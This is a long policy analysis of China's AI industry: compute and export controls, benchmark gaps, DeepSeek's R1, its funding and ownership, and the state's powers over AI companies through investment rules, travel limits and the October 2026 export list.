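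The state may also have some say over who gets new chips. Triolo expects the government to work with Huawei, other chip designers and the manufacturer SMIC to allocate advanced production capacity, which would be a step towards central control of compute. But he expects the first Atlas 950 systems to go mainly to Huawei itself, state-backed clouds, telecom operators, state companies and laboratories that need entirely Chinese equipment. Moonshot and similar companies would probably stay with Nvidia for as long as they could. If he is right, the best Chinese machines will at first be used to reduce dependence on foreign technology, not to supply the companies closest to AGI.

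### Chips or belief?

In ChinaTalk's debate, the Believer blamed China's lack of huge clusters on export controls, while the Skeptic blamed a lack of faith in AGI. These explanations predict different behaviour. If chips are the problem, companies should go to great trouble to get them, buy more whenever a route opens, and cut their plans when it closes. If companies don't believe in AGI, they should buy only what their current customers need, even when more chips become available, and still not build huge clusters.

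Most of what happened in 2025 and 2026 supports the Believer's view on chips. Chinese companies' capital spending more than doubled in a year. They rented perhaps a million H100-equivalents abroad, and smugglers sold hundreds of thousands more. NextFin News reported that Tencent prepaid about 51.4 billion yuan for computing power in one quarter of 2026, which pushed its free cash flow below zero for the first time. When Washington tightened its rules, Wu said Alibaba might have to invest less.

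The $2.4 billion of licensed H200 sales shows that there was demand, but not how much Chinese companies would have bought in an open market, because both governments restricted the trade. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, forecast that three million H200s in 2026 would let China build some of the world's largest AI data centres. That forecast assumed Chinese companies would gather the chips together, which the Skeptic doubted.

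A company could also invest in chips without having any view on AGI. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 53% in a year, with demand from carmakers, banks and biotechnology firms as well as AI laboratories, and Wu expects investments in AI computing to pay for themselves within about three years. The chip shortage explains why Chinese companies don't spend more, but we can't infer from it what they would do with more chips.

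Money is a third explanation, which the debate mostly overlooked. American cloud companies can pay for data centres out of large profits from other businesses, while their Chinese rivals have smaller revenues, as Moody's points out. Even with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips, Alibaba couldn't match Amazon's $200 billion in spending. Funding also depends on whether investors expect AGI, since those who do will cover years of losses. Few Chinese investors would do so in early 2025, but by 2026 they were buying shares in Zhipu and MiniMax.

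The Skeptic's claim that belief was the real bottleneck now looks wrong for the large companies, but it seems to fit the state better. Private companies have borrowed money, paid in advance and gone abroad to get compute. Meanwhile, the government has spread its own data centres across the country, looked for customers for the empty ones and put off a decision on very large clusters. There is little sign that it has given scarce Chinese chips to the companies most committed to AGI, although it could have.

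### Six or seven months

Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than Chinese chips are. Analysts usually measure how far behind a model is by finding when the leading model first reached the same score on a set of tests. When Epoch AI did this for cybersecurity in October 2026, the best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier.

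This estimate covers only one field, and it compares open-weight models with closed ones rather than China with the United States. Alibaba keeps some of its models closed, so the best Chinese model could be better than the best open one. But American companies also have stronger unreleased models, including one of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July. Counting those would make the gap longer. Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests, which makes a trailing lab look closer than it is.

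Other estimates rely on people's preferences. On the ranking site LMArena, users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. In early 2026, American closed models held the top places, and open models from Alibaba, Zhipu and other Chinese companies were not far behind. The votes measure how pleasant and useful an answer seems, but they are a weak test of whether a model can work alone for a day on a hard problem.

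A gap of half a year is surprisingly small for companies with perhaps a seventh of America's compute. This is partly because training one good model takes only a fraction of a country's chips. The rest go to serving customers and running experiments, where a shortage does more harm. Followers also save money by skipping approaches that the leaders have already tried and dropped. Until now, many Chinese laboratories have also trained on the same Nvidia chips as the Americans, in rented data centres. Under the new rule, those data centres have until mid-February 2027 to get American licences. If Washington refuses the licences and the rule works, the gap should start to widen later that year.

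## What did DeepSeek change in policy and investment?

Until DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, few people outside China expected Chinese models to come within months of the American frontier. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had already made AGI the company's aim, and he soon became one of the best-known businessmen in China. Officials could now support that aim with money and chips, or just use DeepSeek's models in existing programmes.

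### High-Flyer's laboratory

Liang, a computer scientist who had co-founded the algorithmic trading hedge fund High-Flyer, founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in July 2023. According to TNW's *China’s Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round*, High-Flyer was DeepSeek's only funder until April 2026. High-Flyer also reportedly owned about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, bought before the United States restricted their export in 2022, which few Chinese start-ups could have afforded. DeepSeek's researchers had mostly trained at public universities, but no ministry, state fund or venture investor had singled the company out for support.

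R1 is a "reasoning" model, which writes out long working before it answers. DeepSeek started from V3, a general language model it had released in December 2024, and gave it mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. The training rewarded correct answers, and the model gradually learned to write longer solutions and go back over its mistakes. OpenAI had released a similar model, o1, a few months earlier but kept the method secret. R1 roughly matched o1 on mathematics and programming tests, and DeepSeek published R1's weights and a description of its training method.

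R1 showed that a Chinese company could reproduce a new American method within months, without a government assignment, using chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with export controls.

### What $6 million paid for

In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek put the model's training cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour for each Nvidia H800 chip. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about two months on the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used. News reports, including TNW's, often attribute this cost to R1 and round it to about $6 million. In *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers put the extra cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000.

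DeepSeek stated in the V3 report that its $5.576 million figure excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. The figure also excluded salaries and the price of the chips. It is roughly what someone who already knew exactly what to do would pay to repeat the final training run on rented machines. Many commentators compared it with the entire budgets of American laboratories, which made DeepSeek look far more efficient than it was. V3 was still cheap to train for its quality.

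The number had large effects anyway. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value on 27 January 2025, as investors questioned whether AI would need so many chips. Chinese officials saw the number as encouraging evidence that good engineering could partly make up for American export controls. DeepSeek itself still treated compute as important. In the first seven months of 2026 it spent about 11 billion yuan on AI infrastructure, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光* ("Details of DeepSeek's 100-billion-yuan funding"). That is nearly 300 times the cost of V3's final training run.

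### Liang meets Li Qiang and Xi Jinping

The Believer in ChinaTalk's debate cites Liang's meetings with the premier and with Xi as proof that DeepSeek "changed the game", but the first meeting came too early to be a response to R1's fame. Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a discussion of the draft government work report on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, so officials must have chosen the guests before the model became famous. They may have chosen Liang because V3 had already impressed people in the industry. R1 is a much more plausible reason for Liang's meeting with Xi, at a gathering of private business leaders on 17 February.

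Liang was one of many guests at that gathering. ChinaTalk noted that the most prestigious seats went to companies that make physical products, such as Huawei, the electronics company Xiaomi and the carmaker BYD. State media used the occasion to reassure entrepreneurs that the Party supported private business. The message mattered after the crackdown of 2020 to 2022, but it was addressed to the whole private sector. A friendly meeting also guarantees little. In 2013 then-premier Li Keqiang praised Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, for creating jobs, but regulators still cracked down on the company in 2020.

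Premier Li Qiang's March 2025 work report is better evidence of what the government took from these meetings. He promised to continue AI Plus, which had been in the previous year's report, and to support "the extensive application of large AI models". He also mentioned AI-enabled phones and computers. He did not mention a national effort to reach AGI, whether or not Liang had argued for one. Around the same time, Li visited China's big telecom operators and urged them to make better use of their computing resources. Two of them, China Mobile and China Telecom, invested in DeepSeek the following year.

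### Hospitals, hotels and air conditioners

Chinese organisations began installing DeepSeek's models within weeks of R1's release. Singer and Sheehan describe doctors using them to help plan treatment, hotel groups using them for customer service, and officials using them to search for missing people. Tencent added DeepSeek to WeChat, and ChinaTalk found that even air conditioner makers were advertising it.

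Open weights made this rush possible. A hospital or city government could download the model and run it on its own computers, without sending confidential records to another company or paying DeepSeek.

Politics also drove adoption. State-owned companies and local governments were eager to impress their superiors and led the rush, even though many of the local governments were deeply in debt. Singer and Sheehan compare it to the rush that followed the 2017 AI plan, when many of the same organisations hurried to buy and promote AI. An agency could announce that it had "connected to DeepSeek" after adding little more than a chat window to its website, so the number of announcements is a poor measure of use.

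Most of these users treated DeepSeek's model as a convenient tool, even though the company was pursuing AGI. Hotel owners could use it for a chatbot, and local officials could install it, without sharing Liang's ambitions or having any opinion on AGI.

### Already under way

Several measures that people associate with DeepSeek began before R1. The state-backed National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, worth 60 billion yuan, was registered on 17 January 2025, three days before R1 came out. The Bank of China announced its trillion-yuan pledge later that month with several ministries present, and could hardly have organised the pledge and the event in response to R1.

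| Measure | Date | DeepSeek's likely influence |
|---|---|---|
| AI Plus as a slogan | By March 2024 | None on the idea, but R1 made it cheaper to carry out |
| National AI fund | 17 January 2025 | None on its creation |
| Bank of China pledge | January 2025 | Little or none |
| DeepSeek models in agencies and firms | From early 2025 | Direct |
| AI Plus programme with adoption targets | August 2025 | Probably some |
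| "Explore" clause on general AI | March 2026 | Unclear |

After R1, policy therefore mostly continued in the same direction, but faster and with more confidence. The State Council could set a target of 90% adoption more easily once good Chinese models were free to download. Singer and Sheehan describe a return to the "core focus" on spreading AI through the economy. Officials also watched DeepSeek more closely. Authorities in Zhejiang, its home province, reportedly began screening investors before they could meet the company's managers.

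DeepSeek may still have moved the government towards AGI gradually. The clause on general AI entered the Five-Year Plan 14 months after R1, and having a Chinese company near the frontier made exploring AGI at home more believable. Qian's account of scientists and companies gaining influence with top leaders fits this explanation. But no public record connects the clause to DeepSeek, and the clause is a very small change compared with what the government did to promote applications in the same period.

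### "Almost making me believe in AGI"

Investors reacted more strongly than officials, at least in what they said. Allen Zhu had called believers in AGI delusional and seen no point in funding Chinese generative AI start-ups. In February 2025, he said that DeepSeek was "almost making me believe in AGI". He stopped short of saying he did believe in it, and an investor can decide that Chinese AI companies are worth buying without expecting them to build AI that matches human intelligence.

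DeepSeek's success did not immediately end the shortage of venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups. Singer and Sheehan report that venture investment in these companies fell by nearly half in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier. Many of those deals would have begun before R1's release, so the figure is a poor measure of how investors reacted to it. State investors filled part of the gap, with several state-led funds investing in Zhipu that March.

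By June 2026, private investors valued Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax far more highly than they had in early 2025. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Zhipu had a market value of $95 billion, investors valued Moonshot at $30 billion, and MiniMax's listed shares were worth $17.7 billion. R1 had helped persuade investors that Chinese laboratories could compete, but so had a year of good models from other companies and enormous increases in the value of American companies.

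DeepSeek could not benefit from this while it refused outside money. It changed its mind only in April 2026, the month it released V4, which runs on Huawei chips according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. V4 was a much larger model, and training and serving models of that size had become expensive even for a rich hedge fund.

### The Big Fund that did not lead

In mid-April DeepSeek was seeking about $300 million in its first funding round, at a valuation of $10 billion. By 22 April it was negotiating with Tencent and Alibaba at a valuation of more than $20 billion. In early May the *Financial Times* reported that the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund (the "Big Fund") was in talks to lead the round at about $45 billion. Beijing created the Big Fund in 2014 to build a domestic chip industry, so a large investment in a model developer would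 have been a significant change.

TNW took the report as the clearest sign yet that Beijing had made DeepSeek a central bet in frontier AI. It predicted that the company would become a "state-backed national champion" and gain better access to government customers and more protection from regulators, but also face more political expectations.

Jiang reported that Liang, not the Big Fund, led the round that closed in June, investing about 20 billion yuan of his own money out of a little more than 50 billion. Tencent invested about 10 billion yuan, and the battery maker CATL and its affiliates about 5 billion. The Big Fund took part only indirectly, as the main backer of the national AI fund, which invested about 1 billion yuan.

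Liang also imposed unusual terms. All outside investors except the national AI fund had to put their money into a partnership that he controlled, give up their votes and agree not to sell for five years unless DeepSeek listed its shares sooner. The fund bought shares directly and kept its votes. Liang had prepared for this by raising his own direct holding from 1% to 34%, and 钛媒体 reports that he held all the voting rights before the outsiders invested.

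The company's value is less certain than these terms. Jiang's source put it at about 400 billion yuan. But 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026) ("DeepSeek completes first funding round; several listed companies hold indirect stakes") reports that, according to the company register, the partnership received 8.52% of the company and the national AI fund 0.28%. If outsiders paid about 31 billion yuan for this combined 8.8%, the company was worth about 350 billion. The newspaper estimated 320 billion to 350 billion, based on smaller investors' disclosures.

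### 28.5 billion yuan from the state

DeepSeek began a second funding round a few weeks later but suspended the talks in July, after a transcript of remarks attributed to Liang spread online. Fan and Li (2026) report in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that the remarks concerned China's dependence on Nvidia chips and its persistent lag behind the United States. They write that the pause was partly due to Liang's frustration at seeing the remarks published, but they could not confirm that the transcript was genuine.

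By October DeepSeek had raised 105.5 billion yuan, about $15.8 billion, at a valuation of about 615.5 billion yuan. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* first reported the details, which the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (智东西) relayed. State investors provided about 27% of the money, compared with 2% in the first round.

| | First round, June 2026 | Second round, October 2026 |
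|---|---|---|
| Total raised | About 51 billion yuan | About 105.5 billion yuan |
| From Liang himself | About 20 billion | None reported |
| From state investors | About 1 billion | About 28.5 billion |
| State money that carries votes | About 1 billion | About 1 billion |
| Value of DeepSeek afterwards | About 350 billion | About 615.5 billion |

The register offers a check on the 27%. Yang (杨, 2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* ("DeepSeek's 100-billion-yuan funding is completed"), lists each member's share of the second investor partnership. Those shares work out at roughly 8 billion yuan each from China Mobile and the brokerage CITIC Securities, 5 billion from a fund linked to the insurer China Life, 3 billion from China Telecom and 2 billion from the investment bank CICC. With the national AI fund's 1 billion, this makes about 26% of the round. Adding a fund linked to SMIC, the partly state-owned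 chipmaker, brings it to 27%. The true share of public money could be a little higher, because some funds on the list that look private may have state investors.

The reported figures for the national AI fund's contribution are also consistent with its shareholding. *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* ("Liang Wenfeng's stake diluted: DeepSeek's top five shareholders revealed"; 川观新闻, 2026) reports that the fund received new shares in November equal to about 0.16% of the company. At a company value of 615.5 billion yuan, those shares are worth about 1 billion yuan. The fund's 0.28% stake in the first round was worth about 980 million yuan, which matches the amount for that investment in Guo Wenqing's (郭文青, 2026) *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* ("DeepSeek's second round is completed: who are the 31 investors?").

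All this money gave the state very little voting power. Guo Wenqing reports that investors who joined through the second partnership also have no votes. State investors now hold about 5% of DeepSeek in economic terms, but only the national AI fund's 0.39% carries votes. Liang owns 99% of the company that manages both investor partnerships, and he also appears to control DeepSeek's largest shareholder, a Ningbo partnership that holds 49.7%. If votes follow the registered shares, he has about 99.6% of the votes. His economic share is smaller, about 67% by the estimate in IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) ("Liang Wenfeng keeps absolute control after DeepSeek's new funding round").

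These figures come from leaks and company registers. Liu (刘, 2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地* ("DeepSeek's 100-billion-yuan funding completed?"), points out that DeepSeek had not confirmed the amount or the terms by late November. The registers also don't show private agreements, so the national AI fund might have a veto or a right to information that its tiny stake would not normally give it.

### National champion or Liang's company?

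The funding supports two different accounts of DeepSeek. In one, Beijing has taken a successful private laboratory under its protection. State investment rose from about 1 billion yuan to 28.5 billion within four months, and big state companies rarely put billions into a start-up without some political approval. China Mobile and China Telecom own cloud services and can bring government customers. Investors connected to the memory maker CXMT and to SMIC might help DeepSeek get Chinese-made chips, which the government wants it to use. The state is also the only outsider to which Liang gave voting rights.

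In the other account, Liang needed money and took it from the state on his own terms. Yang found that investors who asked for changes were mostly told they could not negotiate, and that investors received little information about the company. DeepSeek also rejected at least one would-be investor whose name a fund had submitted. One state investor dropped out because its rules barred it from investing through a structure like Liang's. Such rules may also explain why the national AI fund invested directly. If so, its votes are weaker evidence that Beijing wanted control than they seem.

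The timing favours the second account. The Big Fund had the chance to lead in May and did not, either because it disliked the terms, Liang refused it, or the reports had exaggerated its interest. Most state money arrived in the autumn, when each share cost over 40% more than in June. A government that had decided to take over DeepSeek would probably have bought earlier and insisted on voting rights. These state companies behaved more like the other investors, who were also competing to invest. CITIC Securities had a clear commercial reason to take part, since DeepSeek has hired it to prepare a listing on the Shanghai stock exchange.

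Still, voting rights are only one source of influence. Liang depends on the government for permission to operate and will need regulators to approve the listing, so he has good reason to please officials who own no shares. Although the shareholder list can show that the state didn't buy control of DeepSeek, it isn't evidence of how often Liang would refuse a request from Beijing.

Both accounts can be partly true, because a founder can keep control of his company while the state decides it wants the company to succeed. The evidence doesn't support TNW's stronger prediction from May that state money would make DeepSeek noticeably less independent. So far nobody has reported that the investors changed its research.

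### Research before revenue

Before the first round closed, Liang told these investors that he would put basic AI research and AGI ahead of short-term profit and would keep publishing open models. One person told Jiang that Liang said he was interested only in what made models more intelligent.

His company's accounts are consistent with this. 钛媒体 reports that DeepSeek had revenue of only about 475 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026, so it spent about 23 times as much on AI infrastructure as it earned. Some of that infrastructure serves customers, but a company that cared mainly about quick profit would be unlikely to have spent that much.

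The 28.5 billion yuan (about $4.3 billion) is therefore important evidence on whether China funds AGI. It is roughly 14 times the reported spending on the national AI "megaproject", and it went to a company that openly says it wants to build AGI. No other known investment of Chinese state money in such an organisation is nearly as large. It partly meets the third test of a national project, that the state concentrates public money on AGI.

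The share purchases are only partial evidence of a centrally directed AGI project, because several institutions bought the shares for different reasons. Yang found that industrial investors mostly hoped to use DeepSeek's technology in their own businesses, while financial investors looked at the likely return. Many also wanted to support Chinese models in general. The private investors were just as varied. One fund that invested 7.5 billion yuan had raised part of it from the bubble-tea chain Mixue and the mining company Zijin, whose participation does not suggest that they have an AGI strategy.

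The national AI fund, the only investor whose purpose is national AI policy, has put about 2 billion yuan into DeepSeek, or roughly 3% of the fund's 60 billion. If Beijing had chosen the company as its route to AGI, the share would probably be larger. The fund's managers seem to have wanted a stake in an important company while keeping plenty of money for other investments.

Chips were the main reason DeepSeek doubled the size of the second round. During the four months of fundraising, the price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose in China from about 15 million yuan to 19 million, more than five times what buyers paid in most other countries. At that price, DeepSeek could buy about 44,000 chips if it spent the entire round on them. The company also wanted a reserve in case an AI bubble burst, because shares in Zhipu and MiniMax had fallen sharply once early investors were free to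 sell. Chip prices and the risk of a crash would have pushed any ambitious Chinese laboratory to raise money in 2026, even one without the fame that R1 brought DeepSeek.

The planned listing will test Liang's promise. He can outvote the new shareholders, but a falling share price could still make it harder for DeepSeek to raise money or keep staff. DeepSeek appointed its first chief financial officer in September, and Liu reports that it intends to file its prospectus around the end of 2026 and list in 2027. The prospectus should reveal more about what the national AI fund received for its 2 billion yuan.

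## How far does the state control the AI companies?

Liang Wenfeng holds almost all the voting rights in DeepSeek, but the Chinese government has a say in where its engineers travel, which foreigners may invest in it and what technology it may transfer abroad. These powers do not necessarily mean that the government decides what DeepSeek works on.

A government can influence companies in three ways. It can forbid them from doing something, such as selling themselves to Americans. It can favour a choice by making it more attractive with money, customers or permits. It can direct research by setting a task, as Mao's government did for factories and institutes. Only directing research meets the fifth test of a national AGI project, which is that the state tells companies what to research.

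### Meta buys Manus

Manus, an AI agent built by a Chinese start-up, became famous in spring 2025. According to Rong Zhihui (荣智慧, 2026) in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* ("No escape now: China's 'AI ban' shakes the world"), the company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer, and in December Meta announced it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Within two weeks several Chinese ministries were investigating.

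In March 2026 officials called the two founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing for meetings and then barred them from leaving China, according to Quartz (2026), which cites Reuters. On 27 April the NDRC's foreign investment review office prohibited the purchase and told all parties to withdraw. Its short statement did not name Meta, according to BNN Bloomberg's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). In August Manus announced that the deal was off and that it was independent again.

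Beijing was able to undo Meta's purchase of Manus, a firm based in Singapore, largely because the founders were within its reach. But it took about eight months, and in April former Manus employees were still working in Meta's Singapore office. The ban could return the company to its founders, but Meta would still have what it had learned.

The case is weak evidence of a plan for AGI. Manus did not train its own frontier model, and its agent ran largely on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude. Chinese officials wanted to protect talent and technology in general and to discourage imitators. Researchers at Fudan University, whom Rong quotes, use the phrase "bathing" before going abroad to describe a start-up that develops its technology in China, sets up a shell company in Singapore and sells the package to a large American company.

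### American money and foreign trips

While the Manus case was still open, the NDRC and other agencies told several private technology companies to refuse American capital unless the government approved it. Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026) names Moonshot among them, and Reuters, citing Bloomberg, adds StepFun, another AI start-up. Regulators had also decided on similar limits for ByteDance. Reuters first wrote that they had "told" ByteDance, then corrected this, so the company may not yet have been told.

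The reports rely on unnamed sources. If the reports are right, companies need permission but do not face a complete ban. The practical effect may also be modest, because Washington had already restricted the same investments. Since January 2025 American investors have needed to notify or get approval from the US Treasury before buying shares in Chinese companies that develop certain AI systems, according to The Next Web's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms*. Still, a government desperate for AGI would hesitate to block investment in laboratories that were short of money.

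Beijing has also restricted travel. Bloomberg reported on 28 September 2026, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, that authorities had limited foreign trips by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek since the start of the year. Officials had recently told some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children needed permission too, even for short trips. Bloomberg's sources are anonymous, but the founders of Manus also faced travel restrictions. *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026) also describes new rules that let authorities stop engineers and founders from leaving.

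Of all the state's restrictions, the travel limits on AI researchers most resemble how governments treat nuclear scientists. They suggest that China's leaders regard these researchers as strategic assets. But employers still choose what the researchers work on. Bloomberg also expected the limits to push ambitious specialists to decide early in their careers whether to stay in China or leave, so the country could lose some of its best students.

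InternetUA mentions a September report that China's internet regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot on suspicion of passing users' queries to Claude. Officials evidently did not think the two laboratories too important to investigate.

### The October export list

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. They would ban some exports completely, including large models trained on what China classes as "core data". Companies would need a licence for others. According to Rong, the core technology of a large model would need one if the model met any of three conditions:

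- its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

Separate limits apply to AI agents. One covers technology that can break a job into 20 or more steps and complete at least 90% of them successfully, and another covers systems in which 60 or more agents work together. The limits are based on size and performance, and none refers to AGI.

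The ministries' new rules exempt technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. New open-source releases would get an automatic licence, which Xinhua describes with a phrase meaning roughly "file and ship". Rong points out that Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than two trillion parameters, but ERNIE can't use the exemption because it is closed. Rong adds that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has only 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the top ten, would barely be affected because DeepSeek has already published its weights.

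A Chinese company would therefore find it easier to give its best model to the whole world than to install a secret one on a single foreign customer's servers. The exemption for existing models is partly practical, because nobody can recall weights that people everywhere have downloaded. But the government chose to make licences for future releases automatic, which would be strange if it expected the first AGI to bring a decisive advantage. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* gives a better reason, that foreign developers improve the models Chinese companies release, which partly makes up for the shortage of chips.

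The rules also do not cover online services. A foreigner can use a restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface, because the technology stays where it is. A company that deploys the model abroad on its own cloud may qualify for an automatic licence.

Officials had considered stricter measures than those in the October draft. In July they met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Later that month, lab leaders told Graylin and colleagues that they felt no pressure to close their models, which is compatible with the meetings if they were consultations. The commerce ministry says it also heard the main companies' views before it published the draft.

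The public could comment until 15 November, but exporters had to register listed technologies from the day the draft appeared. The requirement covers any transfer of control over the technology to a foreign entity, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. Officials would therefore learn of another sale like that of Manus before it happened. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that six days later, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the account as saying that other companies could "continue with their commercialization efforts as usual".

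Catherine Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), thinks Beijing is not stopping the flow of models now but is showing that it could. Webster, in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), concludes from Xi's July speech that the government has not yet decided how to balance openness and control. An automatic licence suits that uncertainty because officials can later make approval less automatic.

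### Favours and their price

Officials can also influence companies by offering them favours. Different parts of the state grant these favours, and most ask for something other than AGI in return.

| Favour | Who decides | What the company gives |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | State funds and state-owned companies | Shares, though in DeepSeek's case few that carry votes |
| Subsidised computing | Mostly cities and provinces | Usually a local office or use of local data centres |
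| Public contracts | Agencies, hospitals and state-owned companies | An approved model, often one that runs on Chinese chips |
| A quicker stock listing | The securities regulator and the exchange | Published accounts and a record that satisfies officials |

In July 2025, Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of vouchers that AI companies could use to rent computing power more cheaply. These vouchers lower the cost of experiments without determining which ones the companies run.

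In June 2025, the securities regulator opened a listing route on Shanghai's technology exchange to unprofitable AI companies. The chip designer Moore Threads passed the exchange's review 88 days after applying, very quick for China. DeepSeek will need the same kind of favour for its planned listing.

The state's strongest demands on AI companies concern chips. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the internet regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. Two months later Reuters reported official guidance that new state-funded data centres should use only Chinese chips. Under the guidance, projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them. Some local governments also cut electricity bills for data centres using Chinese chips,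 which need more power than foreign chips to do the same work.

The state's support for AI companies overlaps with its restrictions on them. A company that takes public money for a data centre accepts the condition on chips, but the instruction about Nvidia's product also applied to companies spending their own money. In both cases, the laboratories lose research time because they have to adapt their software.

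This is some of the best evidence on the sixth test, whether other aims give way to AGI. Officials repeatedly chose to build up a Chinese chip industry over getting the laboratories more computing power sooner. A government that expected AGI within two or three years would probably have let its best laboratories buy as many Nvidia chips as they could, while one that expected a contest lasting decades might reasonably accept a delay to escape American control. The guidance is therefore evidence against a rush to build AGI, but not against a long-term interest in it.

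### Has Beijing set a laboratory's research goal?

The Chinese state is not publicly known to have set the research goal of a leading private AI laboratory, merged two such laboratories, or moved chips or staff from one to another, though some episodes come close.

In 2017 the science ministry picked companies to lead national AI "platforms": Baidu for self-driving cars, Alibaba for city management, Tencent for medical imaging and the speech-recognition company iFlytek for voice technology. The ministry was mostly giving official titles to existing businesses, since each company was already working in its field. None had to leave the other fields to its rivals, and Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent all went on to build competing language models.

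DeepSeek's attempt to train on Huawei chips is a better example of pressure on research. According to the *Financial Times* in August 2025, authorities encouraged the company to use Huawei's Ascend chips for the successor to R1. Training kept failing, even after Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's office. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model, and the release was delayed. The authorities had influenced the company's choice of equipment and set back its research, but Liang still set the research goal, and nobody has reported that DeepSeek was punished for switching back.

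The companies' ties to the armed forces and security services are harder to assess. The US government put Zhipu on its trade blacklist in January 2025, saying it had helped China's military modernise, which the company disputed. That June an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was supporting China's military and intelligence operations and that its name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records linked to the armed forces. Reuters could not verify the claim. Such a record might mean only that an army institute wanted a computer able to run DeepSeek's free model, which requires no help from the company.

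The October export list provides more official evidence. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports a proposed ban on exporting agents that serve national defence, critical infrastructure and core government work. Officials probably expect Chinese developers to build these agents, since they would otherwise have little reason to propose the ban. China's 2017 intelligence law also requires every organisation to support intelligence work, so the security services can demand that a company help them and keep that help secret. They may already have made such demands of the laboratories. But access to a company's data or models would be different from an order to build AGI, and there is no public sign of such an order.

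### From veto to command

The Chinese government can stop founders from leaving the country, cancel a multibillion-dollar sale and choose who may invest, so it could perhaps take over the laboratories whenever it liked. If so, the absence of a national AGI project in 2026 means little, because Xi could quickly order one. The travel limits already keep the necessary people in China, and the crackdown that began in 2020 showed that famous founders give way quickly when the Party insists.

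The state can make AI companies obey regardless of who owns them, but its ability to direct their research is much less certain. Officials could probably install new managers at DeepSeek within weeks, whoever holds its shares. They can forbid a sale just by saying no and checking that the company complied. Directing a laboratory is harder because they must choose between technical approaches, recognise when an experiment is failing and keep researchers working well on a project that the researchers didn't choose. China's atomic bomb programme managed this by leaving much of the science to scientists, but the Americans had already shown that a bomb was possible.

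Computing power is a more immediate obstacle to a state takeover. Beijing can't seize the rented data centres abroad where the laboratories do much of their frontier training. An openly state-run project would also give Washington a strong reason to cut off whatever access American rules still allow. Taking control of the laboratories now could therefore leave them with less computing power than they have as private companies. This obstacle will shrink if Huawei and its suppliers learn to make enough good chips.

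Beijing could contract with an AI company more easily than it could seize one. It could promise the company money and Chinese chips in return for a specified result, much as Groves did with DuPont and as China now does in its chip consortia. Some organisation would need the authority to take those chips from other users, and the contract would need a more precise goal than exploring paths to general AI. Even then, the result could take years, as the prototype did in the secret lithography project that Huawei coordinated. The state's power to command companies is a reason to watch for a change of policy, but it is poor evidence that leaders have already decided on one.

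The first sign outsiders saw of a single national project would probably be a shortage of chips. Huawei and Alibaba sell computing power to thousands of businesses, which would complain about longer waits and higher prices if the project took a large share. Researchers from rival companies might start to appear under the same new employer, or stop publishing. DeepSeek might cancel its listing because a prospectus would reveal too much, and officials might drop the automatic licences for open-source releases. Any one of these changes could have an ordinary commercial cause, as when Alibaba kept some of its models closed, but several within a few months would be much harder to explain that way.

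### Washington's powers over its own laboratories

The American government can also forbid a great deal. It reviews foreign takeovers, restricts American investment in Chinese AI and decides who may buy advanced chips. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two AI models, according to a weekly bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre. The 6 July bulletin reported that the department had revoked an export-control order on Anthropic's main models. For a few weeks, Washington seems to have restricted foreign use of leading models more tightly than Beijing proposed to in October, because Beijing's proposal did not restrict online access.

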